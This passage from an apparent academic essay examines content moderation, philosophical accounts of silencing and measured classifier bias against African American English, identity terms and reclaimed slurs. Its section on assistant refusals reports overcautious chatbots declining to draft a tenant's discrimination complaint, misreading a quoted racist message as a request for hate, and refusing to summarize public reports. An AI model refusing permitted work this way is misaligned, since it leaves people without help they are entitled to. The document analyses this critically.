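People may respond by changing how they write. El Touny (2026), in *Silenced by Design*, describes users who put asterisks inside words so that automated systems won't remove posts about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. If they leave things out, that resembles testimonial smothering, but Dotson requires an audience that shows it can't take the content in, and the readers may be able to. The smothering would then have to come from the company's ignorance of how a community talks, which could fit Dotson's account if that ignorance is reliable and does harm.

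### "Death to Khamenei"

If filters misclassify posts, platforms need a principle for deciding which interpretation of a post to act on. Fisher and Howard (2024) develop one in *Ambiguous Threats*, using a case from Facebook. In July 2022, a user in Iran posted "death to Khamenei" in Farsi in a public group supporting freedom for Iran. The post included a cartoon of the supreme leader's beard as a fist gripping a blindfolded woman in a hijab, with a caption attacking the government's treatment of women.

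Another user reported the post as hate speech. Meta's moderators decided it wasn't, but removed it under the rule on violence and incitement. Meta normally allows people to wish death on someone, but not if the target belongs to a high-risk category such as heads of state. The author received a strike and could not post or comment in groups for thirty days. Meta's automated systems gave the appeal low priority, and it was closed without review.

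The author then appealed to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review such decisions. Meta restored the post as newsworthy but still held that it broke the rule. The Board disagreed, ruling that the post had never broken the rule because Farsi speakers testified that the phrase is a protest slogan closer to "down with Khamenei".

In Austin's terms, the Board was asking about the illocutionary act, whether the user had threatened or criticized. Meta was weighing perlocutionary effects, the risk to Khamenei against the value of letting people see the protest. Fisher and Howard find that each also confused the act with its effects. The Board, for example, remarked that "death to Rushdie" would be more serious because someone had tried to kill Salman Rushdie. That attempt shows that a threat against him would be more dangerous, but not that the words are a threat.

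Two invented cases show why the difference matters. In one, a celebrity who knows of no plan for violence posts a peaceful criticism, and a few fanatical followers are likely to attack the person criticized. In the other, a user tells a handful of followers to kill Khamenei when he leaves his compound at 10 a.m., which nobody could actually do. A rule based on likely effects would remove the criticism and keep the call for murder. It would also require moderators to predict consequences, which they do badly, and would make what a speaker may say depend on how the worst people in the audience might react.

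Fisher and Howard therefore put the illocutionary act first. Moderators should leave a post up if it performs a legitimate act, such as criticizing, and take it down if it performs an illegitimate one, such as threatening. They should ask whether the post is likely to do more harm than good only if the act is unclear. The act is what a reasonable audience would take it to be, given the language, the speaker and the context. Fisher and Howard put the act first because, in their view, people have a right to argue and criticize but no right to persuade. They also advise that automated systems keep evidence about the act separate from evidence about its effects, so that how fast a post is spreading doesn't count towards whether it is a threat.

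This would remove more than American law lets the state punish. *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), which Hornsby and Langton cite, protects even advocacy directed at imminent lawless action unless it is also likely to produce that action. The call to kill Khamenei at 10 a.m. might be protected under that test, but Fisher and Howard would still take it down.

Fisher and Howard's rule helps marginalized speakers by protecting the greeting between friends and the woman who quotes her harasser, provided that the reasonable audience is someone who knows how these people talk. Moderators who don't know can easily mistake themselves for that audience, and the Oversight Board avoided the mistake only by asking Farsi speakers. But the rule is also worrying because it leaves up the celebrity's criticism, even if its target is an ordinary trans woman instead of a head of state and the post leads the celebrity's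 fans to hound her until she closes her account. Fisher and Howard reasonably blame the fans, but a platform that followed their rule would have to be good at catching the fans' own messages.

### Judging by participatory parity

A Marxist-feminist proposal would judge moderation by its effect on groups instead of by single posts. Its standard is the philosopher Nancy Fraser's idea of participatory parity, which means that people at the margins of society can take part in public discussion on equal terms with everyone else. On this view, the usual aim of keeping conversation civil is unfair, because people with little power often have to be rude to be heard, while a bigot can argue for excluding them politely enough to pass a toxicity filter.

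Platforms would then moderate for parity instead of civility, and their systems would account for who is speaking to whom. A migrant-rights activist who swears at a nationalist politician would get different treatment from the politician's supporters swearing at migrants. Platforms would also stop treating all errors as equal when they evaluate a system. Facebook once took down "We Are All Khaled Saeed", an Egyptian page against police brutality, on the day before a planned protest, because its administrator had broken the rule on real names. The page was back within six hours. The takedown would count as one mistake in a table of error rates, but it could have damaged the protest.

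Parity has an advantage over the theories of silencing because it doesn't require anyone to decide whether a classifier can hear. It applies equally to a deletion, a demotion and a refusal. But it is harder to put into practice, because a system that considers identity has to infer it or ask for it. Inferences about race and gender are often wrong, people can pretend to belong to a group, and a list of who belongs to which minority would be useful to a repressive state. The proposal acknowledges these problems, but gives no formula for how much weight an error should get. It also goes further than Fisher and Howard, who look at the speaker and context to find out what a post is doing. Parity would sometimes protect a real insult because of who wrote it, and someone at the company would have to decide whose anger deserves that protection.

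### A request declined and a request misread

An assistant's refusal differs from all of these cases because the user is addressing the assistant itself. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to help her write a complaint that her landlord discriminates against Black tenants, and the chatbot replies that it can't help with accusations against individuals.

The tenant made a request, and the reply fits it. Whether or not software can give uptake, nothing here suggests that uptake failed. People are also free to decline requests, and someone whose request is declined has still made it. If not getting what one asked for were silencing, every unsuccessful request would be a case of silencing.

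The tenant's complaint is a different speech act from her request for help. It is addressed to the landlord, and she hasn't made it yet. If she writes it herself, the refusal makes it take longer and perhaps leaves it less polished. If she gives up, no speech act has misfired, because she has said nothing to the landlord. Langton describes three kinds of silence, and this is the one in which people don't speak at all. The refusal is one of its causes.

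A complaint drafted by a machine can still be the tenant's own speech. Brown reports Fisher's argument that people who prompt a language model don't control the result closely enough to be its sole authors. But Fisher allows that the words become theirs when they adopt them, for instance by pasting them into a post. A tenant surely adopts a letter when she signs and sends it, but the refusal leaves her with none to adopt.

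In another version of the case, the tenant pastes in a racist message from the landlord and asks for help quoting it in her complaint, and the chatbot says that it can't produce hateful content. It treats her request for help reporting abuse as a request for help committing it. This resembles discursive injustice, though it is again unclear whether the hearer is the software or the company. This reply may also be worse for her than the earlier one, because it suggests that she is the abuser when she has just suffered racist abuse. But it is an injustice of Kukla's kind only if the misreading depends on her social identity. If the chatbot gives the same answer to anyone who quotes a slur, it is following a clumsy rule that happens to affect people who receive slurs the most.

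Real refusals are often too vague to classify. El Touny asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarize an article and a report on the use of AI in the war in Gaza. Copilot declined, referring to blocked content without explaining who had blocked it or why, and declined again when El Touny repeated the request later. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all summarized them. El Touny concludes that the refusal felt more like censorship than protection, and places it in a history of censorship from the censors of ancient Rome to the Soviet press. El Touny argues that companies refuse mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits and bad publicity.

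El Touny accepts that some refusals are necessary, such as refusals to help with a crime, and praises Gemini for declining to do a student's assignment while offering to explain it. El Touny's proposed remedies include partial answers, a short explanation for each necessary refusal, and a role for users in deciding what an assistant refuses. The Copilot case is better evidence of inconsistency between products than of censorship. It is one user's experience with two documents, both free to read online. El Touny was also trying to read rather than speak, so if the refusal infringed a right, it was the right to receive information.

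### Users' rights and companies' rights

Brown discusses that right in *Free to Speak, Not to Listen* (Blog of the APA, 2026). He imagines one government that bans chatbots unless they meet safety standards, such as not giving instructions for weapons, and another that bans them unless they present a diversity of political views. Neither law restricts what users may ask. But Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to "receive and impart information", and Brown concludes that users' free speech interests can be harmed even when nobody stops them from speaking.

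Brown doesn't conclude that the laws are wrong. The philosopher Rubén Marciel bases the right to information on people's interests in being well informed and in having well-informed fellow citizens. On one reading of this right, governments must leave chatbots alone, while on another they must step in, perhaps by requiring a fair range of views. Both of Brown's examples concern governments. Article 10 protects people from interference by public authority, and when Copilot declines a request on Microsoft's instructions, no public authority is involved.

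Companies have their own free speech argument. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Texas and Florida laws that restricted how platforms moderate. The states defended these laws as protection for conservatives. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the US Supreme Court that platforms make "expressive choices" when they apply their guidelines to decide what a feed displays and in what order. The First Amendment protects such choices from the government. The Court left open whether recommendation algorithms are speech too, but a federal appeals court held in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) that TikTok's recommendations are its own speech. Brown thinks training a chatbot to respond in a certain way, such as by directing suicidal users to professional help, is at least as expressive as choosing moderation rules.

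He also sees the weak point in companies' claim to be speaking. Under *Spence v. Washington* (1974), conduct is expressive if someone intends it to convey a message and an audience would recognize the message. Users probably don't see a rule against spam, or a chatbot that avoids discussing sex, as a statement by the company. The companies' claim therefore also depends on something like uptake. Hidden demotion fits the test especially badly because users can't recognize a message in something they can't detect.

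Even where the companies' argument succeeds, it applies only to what a government may force them to do. A company can have a legal right to delete a post and still wrong the person who wrote it. Fisher and Howard note that Meta has publicly committed to users' "voice", and they are tempted by the stronger view that large platforms govern public discussion and so have duties like a state's.

### Is "silencing" the wrong word for a refusal?

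There is a strong case that an assistant's refusal only withholds help and does not silence the user. A friend who declines to help with a speech hasn't stopped anyone from giving it. Brown himself notes that philosophers usually understand free speech as a right against interference, which doesn't entitle a speaker to other people's help. The duties that go with this right fall mainly on the state, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech*. An assistant is a private product with competitors, and the user can write the text herself or ask another chatbot, as El Touny did. She also knows that she was refused, while the author of a demoted post doesn't know that it was demoted.

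Langton's theory supports the view that an AI refusal silences less than one might expect. She argues that free speech requires enabling people as well as leaving them alone, but she means enabling them through rules that make words count as acts, which she distinguishes from resources such as money, literacy and broadcast air-time. A drafting assistant looks like one of those resources. Jacobson's worry about protecting too much also applies. If "silencing" covers a chatbot that won't polish a letter, the word becomes less useful for describing what happens to a woman whose refusal of sex goes unrecognized.

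The part of this case that relies on the company being private is weaker than it looks. Being private matters for constitutional law, but it has never mattered much for silencing. The man who doesn't hear a refusal is a private person, and so are the workers who ignore Celia. The argument depends on the difference between interfering with someone and not helping them.

That difference depends on how people write. Fisher, Howard and Kira (2024), in *Moderating Synthetic Content*, accept that people don't need generative AI to have free speech. But they argue that people don't need social media for it either, and still have a strong claim to use social media because it serves their interests as speakers and listeners. They object to denying people a tool that does the same without a good enough reason. The Future of Free Speech (2025), a free-expression organization, reports that developers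 are also building generative AI into email, word processors and search engines. A keyboard that blocked certain words would interfere with its owner, even if it were a private product. An assistant inside a word processor is not yet like that keyboard, because the user can ignore it and keep typing.

Unequal help raises a different objection. In a village where most people can't write, one man might write letters for every family but one. He owes nobody this service, but he wrongs the family he excludes, and landlords and officials never hear from them. Measured refusal rates would show whether assistants treat any group this way. If they do, the wrong is primarily discrimination, even against a user who can write the letter without help. It also silences a user who can't, such as a tenant with little English and a hearing the next morning.

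## Controlled tests of classifiers on dialect and identity terms

Several arguments about silencing depend on whether a filter makes more mistakes about some groups than about others, which can only be learned by measuring. Researchers have done this in two ways. Some tests change only the group named in a sentence and check whether the verdict changes, which shows how a classifier handles texts about certain people. Others compare how it treats harmless posts in different varieties of English, to see how it handles texts written by those people.

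### How "gay" became a warning sign

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) reported that early versions of a toxicity classifier at Jigsaw gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". They traced the error to the training data, nearly 128,000 labelled comments from pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. "Queer" was five times as common in toxic comments as overall, while "atheist" was no more common. The classifier had learned to treat some of these identity terms, or words that name a social group, as signs of toxicity.

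To measure the effect, Dixon and colleagues put 51 identity terms into the same template sentences, such as "I hate all" followed by the name of a group. This gave them 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. To reduce the effect, they added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data. The passages contained the overrepresented terms and were balanced by length because toxic comments tend to be short. The false positive rates for different terms moved closer together, and their total distance from the overall rate fell by 29%, though some differences remained. The classifier did about as well as before on ordinary comments. Adding the same number of random passages didn't help, so the improvement came from the identity terms, not the extra text.

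Dixon and colleagues also pointed out that a biased score can be unfair to different people depending on how a website uses it. If a site deletes every comment that scores above a threshold, it makes it harder to talk about being gay. But if moderators read every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, the site may publish comments containing "gay" before others.

*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) turned swapping terms into a general test of how a classifier's prediction would change if the text referred to a different group. In the paper's example, a classifier predicts that "Some people are gay" is toxic and that "Some people are straight" is not.

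### Tweets in African American English

A writer can run into a similar problem without naming any group. African American English (AAE) is a rule-governed variety of English used by many Black Americans. Perspective gave the sentence "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and an AAE equivalent, "I saw his ass yesterday", a score of 95%. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) includes this example and examines two collections of tweets, labelled by crowdworkers, that researchers often used to train hate speech detectors. Davidson and others published one, with about 25,000 tweets, in 2017, and Founta and others published the other, with about 100,000, in 2018.

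Sap and colleagues used a program that estimates from a tweet's words how likely it is to be in African American English (AAE). The likelier a tweet was to be in AAE, the more often crowdworkers had labelled it "offensive" in the Davidson data (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the Founta data (0.35). Classifiers trained on these labels repeated the pattern. The Davidson classifier wrongly marked as offensive 46.3% of the AAE tweets that crowdworkers hadn't labelled that way, compared with 9.0% of such "white-aligned" tweets, meaning those in English more typical of white Americans. The equivalent figures for "abusive" in the Founta data were 26.0% and 4.5%. Of the tweets that crowdworkers had labelled offensive or hateful, the Davidson classifier cleared 7.9% of the white-aligned ones but only 1.1% of those in AAE.

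The widely cited 46.3% figure probably rests on a small number of tweets. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) divided the Davidson data in the same way and found that crowdworkers had labelled 97% of the AAE tweets in the test portion as toxic, which left only 49 that a classifier could wrongly flag. The Founta data had far more harmless AAE tweets, so its smaller figures are better evidence.

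The way these studies identify dialect is a more serious weakness. They relied on a program instead of asking the people who wrote the tweets how they speak. The program used census data and 60 million tweets with known locations to learn which words are common where many Black Americans live. But some Black Americans don't use AAE, and some other people do. Some words, such as swear words that are common in those places, may also raise both a tweet's AAE score and its offensiveness score.

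Sap and colleagues partly checked for this by running their classifiers on 5.4 million tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey, 374 of them Black and 3,184 white. Tweets by Black users were about 1.5 times as likely to be classed as offensive as tweets by white users, whereas inferred AAE tweets were about twice as likely as white-aligned ones. The smaller gap doesn't depend on inferring dialect, but because nobody had labelled these tweets, treating it as bias assumes that Black and white users are equally likely to write something offensive.

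### What labellers know about the speaker

Sap and colleagues also ran an experiment on labelling. They asked crowdworkers whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and they asked a third group to consider the author's likely race. Workers who saw only the tweet answered "yes" for 42.5% of the AAE tweets, compared with 33.1% among those who saw the dialect and 30.1% among those asked to consider race.

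Workers who considered race were again less likely to say that the tweets offended them personally, at 18.0% compared with 26.9%. Knowing the dialect made a smaller difference that could have been due to chance. Workers generally found fewer tweets offensive to themselves than they thought someone else would, so detectors trained on their guesses about others would label more tweets offensive than the workers themselves did.

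The experiment supports the view that labellers misread AAE when they lack context. In Fisher and Howard's terms, people who see a tweet without context are a poor substitute for a reasonable audience that knows the speaker and the language. But three-quarters of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment can't distinguish those workers from ones who came to understand the tweets better.

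### Five datasets, and two without the expected gap

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, tested whether the problem extended beyond one or two datasets. They trained a simple classifier on each of five datasets: the two that Sap and colleagues used, and three from Waseem and Hovy (2016), Waseem (2016) and Golbeck and others (2017). They then ran each classifier on tweets by users whom the same dialect program identified as writing mostly in AAE or mostly in white-aligned English. The table shows how often each classifier assigned its main negative labels.

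| Training data | Label | AAE users' tweets | White-aligned users' tweets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and others | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Davidson and others | Hate | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Founta and others | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
| Founta and others | Hate | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Waseem | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Waseem | Racism | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0 |
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
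| Waseem and Hovy | Racism | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5 |
| Golbeck and others | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |

The widest gaps came from the dataset that Davidson himself helped build. For racism, one classifier showed no gap and another showed a reversed gap, but both used that label so rarely that these results are weak evidence. Most of the racist examples in their training data were anti-Muslim rather than anti-Black.

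These rates show how often the classifiers flagged tweets, not how often they were wrong, because nobody had judged whether the tweets were abusive. Davidson and colleagues couldn't rule out that some of the gap reflects real differences in what people wrote. But they would have expected Black users to post less racist speech, since Black Americans are often its targets.

Part of the gap comes from particular words. A form of the n-word ending in "-a", which many Black Americans use innocuously, was fifteen times as common in the AAE users' tweets. Davidson and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only tweets that contained it. The classifier trained on the Davidson data predicted hate less often for AAE users (57.8%) than for white-aligned users (64.5%). A lower rate for AAE users makes sense because the word is more likely to be hostile when an outsider uses it, but the classifier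 still labeled more than half of their tweets containing the word as hate speech. Among tweets containing "bitch", the classifier trained on the Founta data predicted hate 2.7 times as often for AAE users, a wider gap than in the full comparison. Word frequency therefore can't explain the whole gap, although other words in the tweets may also have differed.

The bias can enter the data before anyone labels it. Researchers often find abusive tweets by searching for slurs, and some of the search terms are common in AAE, so the resulting data contains too much AAE and very little harmless AAE. Labellers then read each tweet without its context. Using expert labellers doesn't necessarily solve this. Feminist and anti-racist activists labelled the Waseem data, but the classifier trained on it still marked AAE users' tweets as sexist twice as often. Nearly half of the crowdworkers who labelled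 the Founta data lived in Venezuela, and Davidson and colleagues ask whether all of them understood the English well enough.

### Trying to remove the bias afterwards

Relabelling tens of thousands of tweets is expensive, so researchers first tried to correct the classifiers. Xia and colleagues trained a second program to predict a tweet's dialect from the classifier's internal representation of the tweet. They then adjusted the classifier to make dialect harder to predict while keeping it good at detecting abuse. With the Founta data, the share of harmless AAE tweets wrongly marked as abusive fell from 20.9% to 17.7%, and overall accuracy dropped by about one point. With the Davidson data, that share rose from 38.3% to 42.6%, but it was based on only 49 harmless tweets. Xia and colleagues couldn't remove all information about dialect from the representation without making the classifier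 worse at detecting abuse.

Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, compared several debiasing methods on the Founta data. Their starting classifier wrongly flagged 16.8% of harmless AAE tweets. The best automatic method, which trained the classifier only on the third of the data that was hardest for a model to classify, reduced this to 13.7%. But among tweets whose authors had stated their race, the original classifier flagged 12.6% of those by Black authors and 7.2% of those by white authors. The new one flagged 11.7% and 6.4%, so Black authors' tweets were still almost twice as likely to be flagged.

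Changing the labels worked better. Zhou and colleagues used the language model GPT-3 to translate AAE tweets labelled toxic into white-aligned English. If a classifier judged the translation harmless, they relabelled the original tweet as harmless. This changed 954 labels, or 12% of those on AAE tweets labelled toxic. A classifier trained on the new labels wrongly flagged 12.7% of harmless AAE tweets, and it flagged 10.6% of tweets by Black authors, compared with 6.9% of those by white authors.

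When the first three authors checked 50 of the changed labels, they agreed with 84% on average. They warn against using the method in practice, because GPT-3 had probably seen little AAE and can produce toxic text of its own, and they recommend recruiting AAE speakers as labellers. Their results suggest that much of the bias came from the labels, but a gap of almost four points between Black and white writers remained with the relabelled data.

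### HateCheck

All of these comparisons depend on real tweets with doubtful labels. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) instead wrote short sentences whose meaning hardly anyone would dispute. They interviewed 21 people at 16 British, German and American organizations that deal with online hate, and most of the interviewees had been targets of it. One complained that when people quote someone to call them out, "that will get picked up by the system".

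Röttger and colleagues turned these complaints, along with weaknesses reported in earlier research, into 29 tests. Eighteen contain hate, such as threats, slurs and insults with altered spelling. The other eleven contain harmless sentences that closely resemble hate. "I love immigrants", for example, differs from "I hate immigrants" by one word. Others reject a hateful claim, quote one to condemn it, or use a slur that members of the targeted group have reclaimed to express pride or solidarity. Many sentences are templates that name one of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims or immigrants.

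Five annotators checked every sentence written for HateCheck. Röttger and colleagues dropped any that the annotators didn't almost all agree on, along with others from the same templates, which left 3,728. They also left out jokes, because the people they interviewed didn't agree on when a joke is hateful. HateCheck therefore tests whether a system can handle clear cases, rather than the disputed ones that often reach a human moderator.

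The systems of the time struggled even with clear cases. Perspective recognized 89.5% of the hateful sentences but only 48.2% of the harmless ones. It correctly classified 84% of neutral statements such as "I live with two Muslims" but only 4% of sentences such as "No Muslim deserves to die". It also did badly on reclaimed slurs and on quotations that condemned hate. A commercial rival, SiftNinja, got 86.6% of the harmless sentences right, mainly because it flagged so little, and it caught only 9% of the hateful ones.

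Röttger and colleagues also compared accuracy across the seven groups. Perspective was correct about 80% of the time for each group, but it still failed on harmless sentences. A classifier trained on the Davidson data was correct on only 35% of the template sentences about women, compared with roughly 70% for every other group. One trained on the Founta data was correct on 37% of those about disabled people and 52% of those about women.

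### The same sentence about seven groups

Current models do much better on HateCheck, but one of these gaps remains. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four language models from Chinese companies in September 2026: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on hateful sentences and its accuracy on harmless ones, was above 95% for all four.

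Simple error rates for each group can mislead, because HateCheck doesn't contain the same sentences about every group. Only some groups have reclaimed slurs, for example. Wang and Song therefore used the 421 templates that exist in seven otherwise identical versions, 325 of them hateful and 96 harmless. For each group *g*, they calculated the excess error:

$$\Delta_g = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\left(e_{tg} - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{h \neq g} e_{th}\right)$$

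Here *T* is the set of templates, *e* is 1 if the model gets a template wrong for a particular group and 0 if it gets it right, and *h* stands for each of the other six groups in turn. Suppose a model misses a hateful sentence about women and also misses the version about Muslims, but catches the other five. The template then adds 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83, to the sum for women. If the model misses all seven versions, the template adds nothing, because the sentence was hard whichever group it named. Averaging over the hateful templates gives the excess false negative rate, and averaging over the harmless ones gives the excess false positive rate.

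Most differences in over-flagging shrank or disappeared under this control. GLM, for example, wrongly flagged 10.4% of all harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group, but eight of its thirteen errors about Black people involved reclaimed slurs. On the shared templates, the excess was 3.6 points, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 7.8. These templates contain no reclaimed slurs, so Wang and Song can't be right to attribute the remaining excess to them. That excess comes from at most five sentences and is one of 28 combinations of model and group, so it could easily be chance.

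Some models still missed more abuse when it targeted certain groups. Hy4 missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. GLM's gap was 1.6 points, and MiniMax had no clear gap. Hy4 also missed hateful sentences about immigrants 2.9 points more often.

Each model produced a short explanation of its verdict. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of one individual, but it labeled the version about trans people hate speech. Wang and Song found this contrast in 22 of 30 templates that Hy4 missed for women. They searched the explanations for set phrases instead of reading each one, and a model's explanation may not reflect what produced its verdict. Still, a moderator using such a system would see these explanations and might rely on them.

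Some of these verdicts are less clearly wrong than the scoring implies. People say "that woman" to point someone out, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to the group, so a threat to murder "that woman" could reasonably be read as a threat against one person. A platform should still remove it, but perhaps not as hate speech. This reasoning doesn't apply to "Women are just so sickening", which Hy4 missed, because that sentence is about women in general.

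Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt. The definition lists sex among the protected characteristics, but the gap for women fell only slightly, to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek, and neither fall was statistically reliable. Hy4's gap for immigrants grew from 2.9 to 6.7 points because the definition mentions national and ethnic origin but not immigrants. Hy4 let through 13 sentences it had previously caught, on the ground that immigrants weren't on the list. An operator's written policy may therefore fail to protect a group it names and may reduce protection for a group it omits.

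The number of errors also depends on how the test defines hate speech. All four models gave the wrong answer on the same 26 HateCheck sentences, nearly ten times as many as expected by chance. Twenty-four of these were abuse such as "You are human garbage", which HateCheck labels non-hateful because it doesn't target a protected group. The models applied a broader definition. Deleting such a sentence would count as over-flagging on this test, but few people would call it silencing.

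In the four models that Wang and Song tested, merely naming a group in a clear English sentence no longer causes much over-flagging, so the problem that Dixon and colleagues found seems largely solved there. Wang and Song didn't test American or European models, and HateCheck has been public for years, so current models may have seen its sentences in training. HateCheck also varies the group that a sentence names, not the writer's dialect, so it can't show whether the gaps that Sap and Davidson found have closed. Sap and Davidson measured those gaps in much older classifiers, so current models may have gaps of a different size or none at all.

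### Do over-flagging and under-protection share a cause?

Sabadin and colleagues blame both kinds of error on systems that judge a message by its wording instead of by what it does. For instance, a polite message asking a child to keep a secret may contain no suspicious words. If they are right, the same communities might suffer from both kinds of error.

They disclose a commercial interest in the idea. Sabadin and Harding are founders and executives of Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour, and Kingston is a senior advisor to it. They tested whether existing systems, none of them Tuteliq's, can tell harmful messages from similar harmless ones. They didn't test whether a system that looks for behaviour would do better, because suitable test sentences don't yet exist for harms such as grooming and scams.

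The study used HateCheck for English and *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) for ten other languages. The multilingual version has similar tests but leaves out reclaimed slurs, since most of its languages have no direct equivalent. The study compared hateful statements that contain no slurs, swearing or open insults with harmless sentences that share features with hate. The five systems were a word list, a toxicity classifier, a small and a larger version of the guard model Qwen3Guard, and the guard model PolyGuard.

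Sabadin and colleagues measured how often a system gives a hateful statement a higher score than a harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. They compared this with the balanced accuracy of native speakers who had labelled the same sentences. Of the 55 combinations of system and language, 51 scored reliably below the native speakers. In English, PolyGuard reached 0.87 and native speakers 0.99. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the native speakers had labelled 55% of the harmless sentences as hateful, so their accuracy was easier to match. The comparison also disadvantages the guard models, whose developers built them to judge requests to an assistant, not hate speech on a platform.

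The table shows both kinds of error in three of the languages. The first figure in each cell is the share of harmless sentences flagged, and the second is the share of hateful statements missed. The harmless sentences are deliberately difficult, so ordinary posts would produce far fewer false alarms.

| System | English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 53% / 61% | 4% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
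| Toxicity classifier | 52% / 42% | 44% / 52% | 58% / 19% |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41% / 15% | 43% / 50% | 23% / 72% |
| Qwen3Guard, larger | 26% / 9% | 29% / 63% | 20% / 77% |
| PolyGuard | 61% / 1% | 69% / 16% | 57% / 40% |

The guard models flag Hindi text of every kind, including hate, less often than text in other languages, so a test that measured only over-flagging would make them appear to treat Hindi speakers best. The larger models were much better than the small one in nine languages but barely better in Arabic and Hindi, so the gap between languages grew as the models improved.

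These figures support the claim that current systems often confuse hate with harmless sentences that resemble it. They give much less support to the idea that both errors fall on the same people. For the word list and the toxicity classifier, languages with more over-flagging generally had fewer misses, much as they would if each language had a different threshold. Only PolyGuard's results in Arabic clearly fit the idea. It over-flagged more in Arabic than in any other language and missed more hate there than in any other language except Hindi.

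Even that case is weaker than it looks, because small samples vary and measured error rates will usually differ between languages even when the true rates are the same. If ten languages all had a true error rate of 10% and researchers tested 100 sentences in each, they should expect a gap of about nine points between the highest and lowest. PolyGuard's rate of over-flagging varied between languages by 12.3 points, and Sabadin and colleagues calculated that chance alone would produce a gap of about 12.6. Its higher rate of over-flagging in Arabic may therefore be chance, though its higher rate of missed hate in Arabic is unlikely to be.

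A poor score also doesn't show why a system fails. A model trained on little Arabic will have difficulty separating hateful from harmless Arabic, whether it classifies by words or by behaviour. Sabadin and colleagues accept that recognizing behaviour still requires understanding the language. Their explanation is more convincing for English, where the models have plenty of data and still flag many harmless sentences.

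Wang and Song's results are harder to attribute to a single cause. Hy4 missed "Women are just so sickening" but caught the versions that named other groups, even though the hostile word was the same, so it wasn't judging by hostile vocabulary alone. It also didn't over-flag harmless sentences about women, so in this case a group lost protection without its members' ordinary speech becoming more likely to be flagged.

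## Comparing systems with communities' own judgement of reclaimed slurs

The classifier tests described so far compare a system's output with an answer that researchers fixed in advance, and HateCheck left out sentences that its annotators disagreed on. The right answer is often less clear for reclaimed slurs because it depends on who is speaking and to whom, so some researchers have asked members of the targeted groups to judge the posts.

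### Why the same words can attack or affirm

A group reclaims a slur when its members put a word used against them to their own use. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) adopt the philosopher Robin Jeshion's distinction between two kinds of reclamation. In pride reclamation, the word expresses pride in belonging to the group and becomes an acceptable name for it, as "queer" has. In insular reclamation, the word expresses camaraderie between members but remains unacceptable as a name for the group. Many Black Americans use the n-word in this way.

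*Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) explains that a slur both classifies people and expresses an attitude towards them. When a lesbian greets a friend with a slur for lesbians, she classifies her friend just as a hostile stranger would, but with a different attitude. Sometimes the rest of the sentence reveals the attitude, though a three-word greeting gives a reader much less context than a longer sentence. Sabadin and colleagues point to two HateCheck sentences whose attitudes clearly differ: "That's only natural for a queer like you" and "We fought hard for queer rights".

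Knowing the speaker's identity isn't always enough to tell whether a use of a slur is harmful. A gay man can use an anti-gay slur to insult another gay man, and an outsider can repeat one harmlessly when quoting or discussing it.

### Drag queens, test sentences and gender-queer writers

*Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) used Perspective to score tweets by prominent American drag queens. Perspective rated a significant number of their accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens often trade playful insults, which linguists call "mock impoliteness" and LGBTQ people use to cope with hostility. The comparison suggests that Perspective responded more to rude words than to hostile intent. It doesn't show what a platform would have removed, because an account's overall score doesn't show how many of its tweets would cross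 a removal threshold.

Results were similar on HateCheck's 81 sentences with reclaimed slurs. The four systems that Röttger and colleagues tested classified between 18.5% and 39.5% of them correctly, with Perspective at 28.4%. All four were almost perfect on harmless swearing, so they could recognize innocent uses of swear words but usually not of slurs. They also flagged reclaimed slurs at least as often as hateful ones, so nothing in these results suggests that they could tell the two uses apart. SiftNinja, for example, flagged 81% of the sentences with reclaimed slurs and only 50% of the hateful sentences with slurs. Some of that difference may come from which slurs each set contains, because the two sets don't match sentence for sentence.

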